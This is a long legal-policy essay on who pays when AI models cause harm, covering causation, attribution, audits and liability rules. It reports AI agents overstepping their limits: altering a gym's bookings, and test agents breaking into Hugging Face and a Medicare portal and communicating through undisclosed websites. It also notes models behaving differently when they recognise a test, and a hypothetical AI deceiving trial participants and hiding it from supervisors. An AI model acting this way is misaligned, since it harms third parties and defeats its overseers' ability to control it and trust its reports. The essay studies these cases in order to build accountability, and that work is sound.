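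The crime may not protect the developer from liability. Courts sometimes hold that a deliberate crime breaks the link between an earlier careless act and the harm, but they often refuse when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 decision in which Florida's Supreme Court recognised a duty to guard anthrax against theft by someone who would use it to kill. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues write in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that nuclear operators likewise remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Giving advice is not quite the same as failing to secure anthrax, but a developer that trains its models to refuse requests about weapons can hardly claim that it never foresaw such requests.

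A stronger defence is that the man could have found the same advice elsewhere. Suppose that out of 100 people with his skills, 10 would succeed using textbooks and search engines, and 30 would succeed with the model. The model made the difference for 20 of those 30, so there is a 67% chance that it did for him. That is more likely than not, so the families can win. If 20 people would have succeeded without the model, the chance falls to 10 in 30, or 33%, and the families lose. On these assumptions, the model has to more than double his chance of success before the developer owes anything. Nobody has good figures for either chance, since so few people have tried.

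This defence also gets stronger as the rest of the industry gets more careless. If a rival's model would have given the man the same advice, each developer can argue that its own carelessness changed nothing. A court might refuse to let one careless developer rely on another's carelessness, but the ordinary test of factual cause does not clearly rule out this argument.

Who holds the evidence depends on how the developer released the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can keep a record of the conversations. If the model is open-weight, meaning the developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can download it and run it privately. The only record may then be on the criminal's own computer, and the victims' families may never see it if he escapes. Someone else may also have removed the model's safety training, which gives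 the developer another person to blame.

Ramakrishnan points out that the rules on causation therefore reward developers for choosing the riskier form of release. He argues that negligence law partly offsets this, because a court might find it careless to publish a dangerous model's weights without a good reason. Strict liability would not offset it, because the developer's reasons for publishing would be irrelevant.

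### An agent that acts outside its instructions

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, such as making bookings or writing and running software. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), a government security agency, described a small example that ABC News had reported in August 2026. An AI assistant changed a gym's booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal.

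Suppose an agent interfered with a hospital's appointments in the same way and patients died. There would be no intervening criminal, and the developer could not argue that a textbook would have done the same. The hospital's records would show what happened to the appointments. The developer, or the business that used the agent, would have records of the agent's instructions and actions.

The patients' families would still have to prove that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the deaths. If the developer skipped a week of testing, the families would have to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back. Weil argues that this may be difficult because nobody can trace the reasons for a model's behaviour through its inner workings, and that developers should be strictly liable instead.

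In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rule, enacted by AB 316 as Civil Code section 1714.46, took effect on 1 January 2026.

AB 316 removes one defence but does not make the claimant's case easier to prove. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A Senate analysis from the California Legislature (2025) explains that late amendments clarified the bill's effect on such evidence. DLA Piper's *California delivers a new batch of AI-related legislation* (2025) warned that it was unclear how courts would interpret the ban. The hardest cases will probably be those in which a developer argues that it could not have foreseen what its agent did, because AB 316 allows that argument but bans a very similar one.

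For the worst conduct, a developer does not have a strong argument that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. California's SB 53 already lists cyberattacks and theft by a model acting without meaningful human oversight among the catastrophic risks that large developers must manage. Ramakrishnan also found no lawsuit in which a developer had used this defence. In each case, the developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions. The other promising defence is to blame the business that used the agent, for example for giving it vague instructions and access to systems it did not need.

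### Several firms' models and one failure

Suppose three electricity retailers each use an AI agent from a different developer to decide when to charge customers' home batteries. All three agents respond to the same low price by starting to charge at the same time, each adding 250 megawatts of demand. The local grid fails if demand jumps by 500 megawatts or more. If any one agent had not done so, the other two would still have added 500 megawatts and caused the blackout. So under the ordinary but-for test, no developer's model is a factual cause, even though the three together caused the failure.

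When two fires merge and either one would have burned the house alone, American courts generally treat both as causes. A court could extend that reasoning to the agents, even though none of them could have caused the blackout alone. It would then have to divide the damages and decide whether each developer should have foreseen how its model would interact with the others. The developers' strongest defence is probably that they could not have foreseen the interaction, since each agent's action was sensible by itself and each developer may have tested only its own agent.

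Each developer and retailer would have only its own records, and the grid operator might know nothing more than that demand had jumped. The victims would need somebody with the legal power to collect all these records and compare them.

### Three incidents in 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. The subsequent investigations give some evidence about how well victims can identify the model involved.

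Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered an intrusion around the weekend of 11 July. It contained the attack and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and knew that an autonomous AI system had carried them out. But it did not know which model had been used, or even whether that model was a commercial service or open-weight.

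OpenAI held the rest of the evidence without realising it. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the announcement to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI. On 19 July, OpenAI started investigating a problem in its own test systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that had turned up in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models on 21 July, about ten days after the attack.

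OpenAI said in a statement that its own security team discovered the activity. People familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. Both accounts could be true, but neither suggests that OpenAI would have quickly warned a victim that had not noticed the intrusion.

The Australian government was such a victim. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare at an inbox meant for tips from the public, and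 the agency's staff saw the email the next day. OpenAI said it had spent the time since August "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The government told the public on 24 September, and its investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

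In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real-world systems in pre-release tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic was testing its own models, so it probably identified them from its records.

| Incident | When it happened | Discovery | Public disclosure | Whose records identified the model |
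|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Around 11 July | By Hugging Face before 16 July; OpenAI made the connection on 20 July | Attack on 16 July, models on 21 July | OpenAI's, after comparison with what Hugging Face knew |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By OpenAI, no later than 12 August | 24 September | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's breaches | During tests before release | By late August | Between mid-July and late August | Probably Anthropic's |

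Good records can identify a model, even months later. But the developers cooperated in all three cases, and none of these incidents was a catastrophe. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patients' records, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models. A developer facing billions of dollars in claims would have far more reason to stay quiet or dispute the connection. The developers were also running the agents in their own tests, so they probably had fuller records than they would have of a customer's agent. The table can't include incidents that nobody traced to a model, so it can't show how common they are.

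Outside investigators also depended on OpenAI for access, whereas a state fire investigator does not need a utility's invitation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Three investigators worked on OpenAI's premises over six days. METR and Redwood Research wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

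Outsiders can sometimes find things that a developer has not disclosed. Independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten previously undisclosed websites to communicate during a test, according to PYMNTS's *Independent Investigators Uncover Broader Rogue Activity by OpenAI Agents*. Those agents had left messages on other people's websites, whereas a criminal's private conversation with a chatbot would leave no such trace for outsiders to find.

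### Relaxing or reversing the burden of proof

Ramakrishnan answers Weil by pointing out that American courts often relax the rules on proving causation when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. In one of his examples, from 1962, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard. The crew had last seen the man more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, so nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court still awarded full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the Second Circuit held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. So if a developer skips tests for dangerous behaviour and its agent then behaves dangerously, the victims may not need to prove what the tests would have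 found.

Judges are most willing to do this when they have strong evidence of carelessness, which can be hard to get. Ramakrishnan therefore doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. Without evidence about carelessness, he suggests, judges might dismiss more claims for weak proof of causation, though he admits this is speculative. His reply to Weil is persuasive when everyone knows whose model was involved and the dispute is about whether the developer's carelessness mattered. It is much less relevant when victims cannot identify the model. Strict liability would not help those victims either, because they would still have to sue the right company.

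Some courts have gone further and made the defendant disprove causation. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and his young son drowned in a hotel pool that had no lifeguard, and nobody saw how it happened. California's Supreme Court required the hotel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that keeps no logs.

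If the burden of proof were reversed, developers would sometimes pay for attacks in which their models played no part. A developer with complete logs could search them and show that the attacker had never used its service. The publisher of an open-weight model could almost never show this, so a general reversal would discourage developers from publishing weights. Having fewer open-weight models might leave victims of an attack worse off. When Hugging Face tried to analyse its attacker's actions, the safety systems of commercial models blocked its requests, so it used an open-weight model.

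### Compulsory logs

Requiring developers to keep logs would deal with missing evidence more directly. A law could specify how long developers must keep logs of what their models did, and let a public investigator search them after a disaster. Kierans and colleagues cite aviation software, where standards require documentation and traceability throughout a program's life. They want AI developers to document their tests and the reasons for their decisions about risk. Those documents would help a court decide what precautions were missing, but the court would need usage logs to establish which model a criminal consulted.

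These logs would contain people's questions about their health, marriages and work. Keeping them for years would threaten users' privacy and give thieves something valuable to steal. A shorter period would reduce that risk, but the logs might then be deleted before an investigation starts. OpenAI took up to eight weeks to find the Medicare breach in its own records. Logging also wouldn't cover a model running on a criminal's own computer, and no log can show what the criminal would have done without the model.

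### Paying in proportion to the probability

When it remains uncertain whether a developer caused a harm, proportional liability makes the developer pay a share equal to the probability that it did. Suppose ten attacks each cause $1 billion of harm, and for each there is a 30% chance that the same developer's carelessness caused the attack. On average, the developer caused three of the attacks. Under the ordinary rule it pays nothing, because no victim can show that its carelessness was more likely than not the cause. Under proportional liability it pays $300 million for each attack, or $3 billion in total.

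| Chance that the developer caused each attack | Average harm it caused | Payment under the ordinary rule | Payment under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $3 billion | $0 | $3 billion |
| 60% | $6 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |

Proportional liability can deter carelessness even if there is only ever one attack, because a developer planning ahead would still expect to pay, on average, for the harm its carelessness would cause. But if the probability of causation was 30%, the victims would receive only 30 cents for every dollar lost, and there might be nobody else to pay the rest. The probability would also come from competing experts, and each percentage point would change the payment on a $1 billion claim by $10 million.

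Courts have occasionally used market share instead of estimating a probability for each case. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court allowed this for women whose mothers had taken a harmful drug during pregnancy and who could not tell which company had made it. The drug was essentially the same whoever made it, so market share roughly reflected the harm each company had caused. AI models are not all equally dangerous, so dividing the damages by market share would charge a careful market leader more than a small, reckless rival.

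### Whether a developer that is hard to trace would join

Suppose a developer has $10 billion and faces a 0.5% chance each year of a catastrophe that would cost at least that much. It could qualify for immunity by spending $20 million a year. Outside the safe harbour, it would expect to lose $50 million a year if victims could always trace the harm and prove their case. If their chance of success were below 40%, its expected loss would be less than $20 million, and it would stay out, like the chemical company that victims could rarely trace.

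That chance might be 60% for a developer that runs its models on its own servers and keeps good logs, and 5% for one that publishes its weights. On those figures, only the developer with good logs would join the safe harbour, because the publisher already has little to fear from lawsuits. Victims would then lose claims they had a fair chance of winning. A developer might also find it cheaper to delete its logs sooner than to qualify for immunity.

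Some developers whose models are hard to link to an attack might join the safe harbour because they fear being blamed by mistake. A rich developer might face years of lawsuits over an attack that had nothing to do with its model, and immunity would spare it most of the legal fees. That fear would be much greater if courts made developers prove that their models did not cause the harm.

Compulsory logs would also make joining the safe harbour more attractive. If they raised the victims' chance of success from 20% to 60%, the developer would expect to lose $30 million a year outside the safe harbour, so it would spend the $20 million to join. But even with no safe harbour, the developer would have three times as much to gain from preventing the catastrophe. Better attribution therefore makes ordinary liability a stronger deterrent, so the public has less need to offer a safe harbour.

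## Verification: can anyone tell whether a developer took reasonable care?

Even after investigators trace a disaster to a developer's model, someone must decide whether the developer took reasonable care. A court decides this after the harm and examines one failure, whereas under a safe harbour a certifier must do much of this work in advance, for every failure that might occur. This can work only if the standard specifies the precautions that matter and someone can check that the developer took them. These two conditions are the first two premises of the argument for rewarding compliance.

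### What a certificate can verify

A certifier can check that a safety document exists, that the company followed the procedures in it, or that the risk remaining after the precautions is low. For a haystack, the county could read the farmer's plan for drying hay, ask his workers whether they dried it for the promised number of days, or push a thermometer into the stack to see whether it is heating up, which is what the neighbour mostly cares about.

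A utility inspection can partly measure the remaining risk. Inspectors can test how strong a pole is, and power lines start enough small fires for officials to see whether the number is falling. But inspectors still miss damage. PG&E says a clamp hid the damaged cable that started the Kincade fire.

An AI audit can confirm that a developer has a safety framework and, if the developer opens its records, that staff ran the promised tests. But auditors have no measurement as direct as a thermometer reading to show whether the developer took reasonable care.

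| What the certifier checks | Utility inspection | AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | Yes | Yes |
| The company followed its procedures | Largely, by comparing work records with a sample of lines | Largely, if the developer opens its records |
| The remaining risk is low | Partly, from equipment tests and counts of small fires | Only for particular dangers that testers know how to look for |

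A lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much these checks can differ. Adam Raine, a teenager, died by suicide, and his family alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him. As Ramakrishnan recounts, they also allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to launch before a competitor. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly and that its published safety scorecard showed the model had passed. Anyone can confirm that the scorecard exists, and an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could find out whether staff did the planned testing. Neither fact would establish that the model was safe for a teenager in distress.

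California's new audit laws are mostly limited to procedures. Under the companion law to SB 813, set out in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a covered audit assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a developer needs to comply with state law. The auditor must report whether the developer followed its own safety protocols and describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor could not assess.

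A June 2026 draft of SB 813 went further and would have required IVOs to be able to verify that a model "has achieved and will maintain a level of risk that is appropriate", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The enacted law drops that wording and refers only to assessing a model's risks and identifying the methods used. Legislators were probably right to drop it, because no auditor could honestly have promised that much. But without that promise, it would be a mistake to give an audit the legal effect that the promise might have justified.

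A company can also follow its procedures while ignoring a danger it knows about. Kierans and colleagues cite research finding that, before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, the oversight system in Japan's nuclear industry encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge, and that critical safety problems persisted despite formal compliance.

### Which precautions a standard could name

Some AI precautions are understood well enough to put in a standard. A developer can protect its models from theft, train them to refuse requests for help with weapons, keep logs and watch for misuse. A certifier can check all of these, at least roughly.

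For other dangers, nobody knows which precautions are sufficient. Ramakrishnan points out that some of the most severe risks, such as AI systems escaping human control, are not yet well understood, and that the leading experts and newest information are concentrated inside the companies. In Shavell's terms, firms know more than the regulator, and the first premise is hardest to defend in that situation.

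AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Business groups that opposed the bill in 2025 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent", in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. The qualification in the law suggests that they were at least partly right, though they had a reason to exaggerate.

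Ramakrishnan suggests a way to set a standard without requiring a regulator to list every precaution. After a catastrophe, a legislature could impose extra penalties on a developer that had omitted a concrete precaution used by at least one comparable developer, if that precaution would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. Under this rule, the one company in *The T.J. Hooper* that supplied radios to its tugs would have set the standard for the others. The rule would spread good ideas quickly, but it would do nothing about precautions that no developer had yet adopted. It might also give the few leading developers a reason to agree informally that none of them would adopt a new precaution first.

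### Why a clean record proves little

A developer might argue that the best evidence of its care is that none of its models has ever caused a catastrophe. Simple arithmetic shows how long a record without catastrophes would have to be to support that claim.

Suppose each trial carries the same chance p of an accident, and the result of one trial does not affect the others. The chance of getting through n trials without an accident is (1 − p)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the chance per trial is below p, a certifier needs a record so long that it would be clean no more than 5% of the time if the chance were p or higher:

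(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). The numerator is about −3 and, when p is small, the denominator is about −p, so the minimum n is about 3/p. For p = 1/1,000, the exact minimum is 2,995 trials and the approximation gives 3,000. If one accident happens during the trials, the certifier needs about 4,700 trials.

Showing that a developer's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years of operation without one. If five equally careful developers each operated for three years without a catastrophe, their combined 15 years would rule out only a yearly chance above about 18% per developer.

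A trial could instead be a single request to the model. Running 3,000 test requests is cheap, but the acceptable failure rate per request is much lower. Suppose people send a model a million requests a year about dangerous chemicals, and its safeguards fail on one in 100,000. The model will give dangerous help about ten times a year, yet it has a 97% chance of passing all 3,000 test requests. Ruling out that failure rate would take about 300,000 test requests without a failure.

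Requiring zero failures also rejects models that meet the standard. If the limit is 1 failure in 1,000 and a model's true rate is half that, the model has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 trials without a failure. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about 1 in 58,000. A certifier could allow a few failures, but would then have to run many more trials.

Even these numbers are optimistic for AI, because the formula assumes that every trial tests the same thing. Suppose a developer releases ten versions of a model and each passes 300 trials. If the versions differ in ways that matter, the certifier can count only the current version's 300 trials, not all 3,000, and 300 support a limit of only about 1 in 100. Counting the earlier results means assuming that the changes did not make the model more dangerous, which is what the trials were meant to find out. Connecting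 the same model to new tools raises the same problem.

The trials also have to resemble real use. Criminals try many wordings and share the ones that work, so a low average failure rate provides little reassurance if one wording always succeeds. Testing 3,000 rewordings of one question may also provide little more evidence than a single trial.

Utilities face some of these problems too, since drought can make an old record misleading. But a pole usually changes little from one year to the next, and every catastrophic utility fire begins with an ignition, so counting small ignitions provides some evidence about the risk of large fires. AI developers could similarly count smaller failures, such as agents breaking into systems they were not supposed to touch. Those counts would help in judging the danger from agents, but they would be less useful for judging the danger of a biological attack,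 which may have no smaller version to count.

### What AI tests can support

Tests that look for particular dangers are more informative than a clean record. If a model gives a tester a workable plan for an attack, it can clearly give one to a criminal. A tester's failure to get such a plan is weaker evidence of safety, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. Ramakrishnan quotes Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2026, which found that AI capability "is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it". On one programming test, SWE-bench Verified, performance rose from 60% to nearly 100% of the human level in a year. Suppose a safe harbour protected any model that scored below 50% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. Once every leading model scored near 100%, the test could no longer distinguish a somewhat dangerous model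 from a far more dangerous one. The certifier would then have to rely on the developer's safeguards, which need different tests.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic disclosed in its 2025 system card (a published safety report) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model sometimes said during tests that it thought it was being tested. Ramakrishnan notes that researchers have observed frontier models behaving deceptively in some test environments. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind will not help, even if they reach the number of trials the formula requires. A certifier would need tests that the model could not distinguish from ordinary use, or evidence of how it behaved after release.

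Developers sometimes admit that they cannot tell how dangerous their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it sensibly applied stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for dangerous help with weapons. A certificate of low risk may therefore be impossible to justify even when a developer tests carefully and reports the results honestly.

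Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective today" as a standard for outside testing. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The Assembly committee quotes both statements. Amodei attributed the change to the arrival of the risks, not to anyone having learned to measure them precisely. That is a good argument for requiring tests but a much weaker one for ending liability once a model passes them.

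An accurate certificate would therefore be narrow. It might state that testers with two weeks and full access could not get a specific version of a model, running with specific safeguards, to help with one kind of attack. By Geistfeld's reasoning, this could justify some protection if that version later contributed to that kind of attack, but not if an agent built on the model shut down a power grid.

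### Who pays the auditor

Even a good test is useless if the auditor misreports the result. The best experimental evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, India, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state pollution regulator for two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure pollution. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could audit a plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. Yet auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was often less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had evidently not taken them all.

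The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system with four parts:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit;
- independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant;
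- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some of the plants still under the old system. There, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the reported figures fell just below it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to make such a false report. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from using more honest auditors.

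The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary), mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, so they faced the greatest risk from accurate reports.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all four changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence, though not from the random assignment, that paying for accuracy helped by itself. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

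California's rules for AI auditors adopt very little of this:

| | Gujarat's reform | SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Random assignment | The developer |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a flat rate | The developer may pay, at reasonable market rates |
| Link between pay and results | More pay for accurate readings | No payment may depend on the result |
| Second check | Random, unannounced repeat measurements | None required, though the state can investigate complaints |

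The text of SB 813 published by CalMatters bans fees that depend on an audit's result, but an auditor still has a reason to please a developer that could hire someone else next year. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five years, a harsh report puts up to $10 million at risk. The problem could be worse than in Gujarat, where one team could audit up to 15 plants, because an auditor with only four large AI customers might lose a quarter of its income by upsetting one of them.

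AB 1405 contains some useful protections. Auditors cannot evaluate their own work or negotiate for a job with the developer during an audit. A former employee of the developer who had material responsibility for the subject of an audit must wait 12 months before auditing it. Auditors must keep their evidence for ten years and cannot punish employees who report misconduct. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit, but the final law dropped that rule. Gujarat's old system shows that professional rules can look sound on paper while the party being audited still chooses the auditor.

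Ramakrishnan also points out that former employees of the leading AI developers founded many of the main independent testing organisations, and that some of these founders probably still own shares in those developers. The organisations also rely on developers to give them access to the models voluntarily, so they have a reason not to offend the developers. A legal right of access would help, as would government funding for evaluators, either direct or through a common pool that governments arrange, as Anthropic suggests.

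A legislature could borrow more from Gujarat by having developers pay into a pool, the state assign auditors, and a second team repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests. For that, developers would have to preserve the exact version of the model that the first team examined. Qualified auditors may be too scarce for fully random assignment, but the state could at least choose from those without conflicts. These changes would make auditors more honest. But while an engineer in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and take another reading, these auditors would be assessing a risk that nobody can yet measure.

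### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Auditors depend heavily on what developers have already discovered about their own models. Ramakrishnan argues that liability discourages developers from testing them. Test results can help victims prove that a model caused their losses, and can show that the developer knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages. A developer can also use its tests as evidence of care, but this benefit may not outweigh the risk. Makers of other dangerous products have the same incentive not to test, though regulators often require them to.

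Suppose a developer's new model has a 20% chance of containing a flaw, and testing for it costs $1 million. A flawed model has a 2% chance of causing a $5 billion disaster, which is $100 million of harm on average, and repairing the flaw costs $30 million. Testing the model and repairing the flaw if it is found would, on average, cost $7 million and prevent $20 million of harm, so the developer should do so.

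Now suppose victims would have a 90% chance of winning if the developer had found the flaw and left it, but only a 10% chance if it had never tested. On average, testing and leaving the flaw would cost the developer $19 million, testing and repairing it would cost $7 million, and not testing would cost $2 million. The developer would therefore choose not to test, because that costs the least.

One possible solution is a safe harbour for developers that test and disclose what they find. The table compares it with some alternatives, assuming that the developer can pay all damages.

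| Rule | What the developer does | Its average cost | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Does not test | $2 million | $20 million |
| Immunity for testing and disclosing | Tests, discloses and leaves the flaw | $1 million | $20 million |
| Immunity for testing, disclosing and repairing | Does not test | $2 million | $20 million |
| Fivefold damages if the developer did not investigate | Tests and repairs | $7 million | $0 |
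| Compulsory testing with ordinary negligence | Tests and repairs | $7 million | $0 |

Immunity for disclosure leads the developer to disclose the flaw, which has some value because the public or a regulator might respond to the warning. But the immunity also removes the developer's reason to repair the flaw. If the safe harbour also requires a repair, it becomes too expensive to join. An exception for recklessness does not solve the problem either. If a court had a 50% chance of treating the unrepaired flaw as reckless, testing and not repairing the flaw would cost $11 million on average, and the developer would again prefer not to test.

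A disclosure condition would work better if victims had a good chance of winning against developers that never tested. If that chance were 40%, not testing would cost the developer $8 million on average, so it would test and repair the flaw even without a safe harbour. Somebody would also have to check that a developer had disclosed everything, which is difficult when the undisclosed tests exist only in its own files. Even an honest developer may not know what its files contain, as OpenAI's slow discovery of the Medicare breach showed.

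Ramakrishnan instead suggests that legislatures consider extra damages for developers that harm someone after failing to take reasonable steps to discover and disclose such incidents, or failing to employ independent investigators. Extra damages have little effect on a developer that could not pay even ordinary damages, so after a catastrophe he would consider making directors and senior managers personally liable if they had not hired outside investigators.

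He doubts that any of these changes would be enough. In 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI for the time being. He now thinks the law must require developers to investigate their risks and give independent people the power to check that they do it properly. The example supports him, because compulsory testing prevents the developer from staying ignorant, and ordinary liability then gives it a strong reason to fix what it finds. But this works only if the law specifies the right tests, and a developer would still have little reason to look for dangers the law doesn't mention.

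### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

After an accident, victims may be able to show what a model did but not what its developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes a malfunction doctrine for such cases. Under it, if a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, a jury could infer that the developer had been careless, even without expert evidence about the model's testing or training.

Courts already allow similar inferences in other cases. If a piano falls from an upstairs window onto a pedestrian, a jury can infer that somebody handled it carelessly, because pianos rarely fall otherwise. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Many states have a related rule for products that obviously malfunction. Extending such inferences to AI models under negligence law would be a modest change, but it is still a proposal.

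Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it does something seriously harmful that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as stealing money. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation held by its user or by other people. Encouraging a user to kill himself would count under either definition.

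Under the basic version, the victim can put her case to a jury, which may draw the inference but doesn't have to. It may still believe the developer's evidence that it was careful. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it took reasonable care. Either version would help victims who cannot find an independent expert to testify for them.

One objection is that an easy inference might give victims' lawyers less reason to investigate, and lawsuits sometimes reveal dangerous practices that regulators missed. Ramakrishnan replies that it would be unfair to make an injured person bear extra costs for the public's benefit, and that lawyers will investigate anyway because proof of serious misconduct increases damages. The detailed allegations in the Raine case support his second point.

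How strongly a malfunction suggests carelessness depends on how often careful developers' models malfunction in the same way. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and 10% of their models malfunction in a certain way. If only 1% of careful developers' models do the same, there is a 91% chance that a malfunctioning model came from a careless developer. If 8% do, the chance is only 56%. The inference is therefore strongest for failures that known precautions reliably prevent, and weakest for the new and surprising failures that people fear most from advanced AI. Developers should be free to rebut this inference with evidence of what they did.

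The doctrine also does little for victims who cannot identify the model, or in cases where a model gave a criminal accurate information that seemed harmless at the time. Its value to other victims would depend on the legal effect of the developer's certificate. A jury could weigh a malfunction against an audit under California's new law, but the malfunction would usually be irrelevant if the developer had immunity. If a legislature gave certified developers a presumption of reasonable care, it would have to decide whether a malfunction was enough to overcome that presumption. A malfunction usually should be enough, because an auditor who checked the developer's general procedures may never have examined the danger that hurt the victim.

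## Strict liability, capped liability and compensation funds compared on one AI catastrophe

If nobody can yet certify that a developer took enough care, a legislature could choose a liability rule that does not depend on care. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American nuclear law instead limits what reactor owners pay, regardless of their conduct. Comparing these alternatives with a safe harbour tests the last two premises of the argument for rewarding compliance, which are that someone with money will cover the losses and that, without protection, developers would take less care or supply too little.

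### Making developers pay regardless of care

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, treats catastrophic AI risk as an externality, a cost that a business imposes on people outside its transactions. A tax suits greenhouse gases because every ton of carbon dioxide does similar harm, but nobody can trace a particular flood to particular tons. He thinks AI is the opposite case, because nobody knows how much risk a given model adds, and therefore how large the tax should be, but victims could often trace a disaster to one developer. Such tracing is plausible for an agent running on the developer's own servers, and much less so for an open-weight model on a criminal's laptop. He would therefore make the developer pay for the harm afterwards, without asking a court to decide what reasonable care means when nobody knows how to make very capable systems safe.

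Strict liability does little to deter a developer that cannot pay. Weil's first remedy is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough money to cover itself could not deploy the model. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he said he understood the largest insurance policies to be about $10 billion. He would start by assuming a low limit on what is insurable and let developers prove they could buy more coverage.

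For risks above that limit, he would use punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial of a risky drug cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, which would be divided among the participants as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000.

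Under current law, most developers would avoid these punitive damages because victims could seldom prove malice or recklessness. A legislature could drop that requirement, but the punitive damages here are 200 times the compensation, and courts are reluctant to accept such high ratios, partly because of constitutional limits.

The scheme also depends on smaller accidents happening first, as Weil acknowledges. If the system had only a 10% chance of causing one, its developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk valued at $2 billion. A jury could correct for this by awarding $20 billion, but few developers could pay that much, and inability to pay is the problem the punitive damages were supposed to solve.

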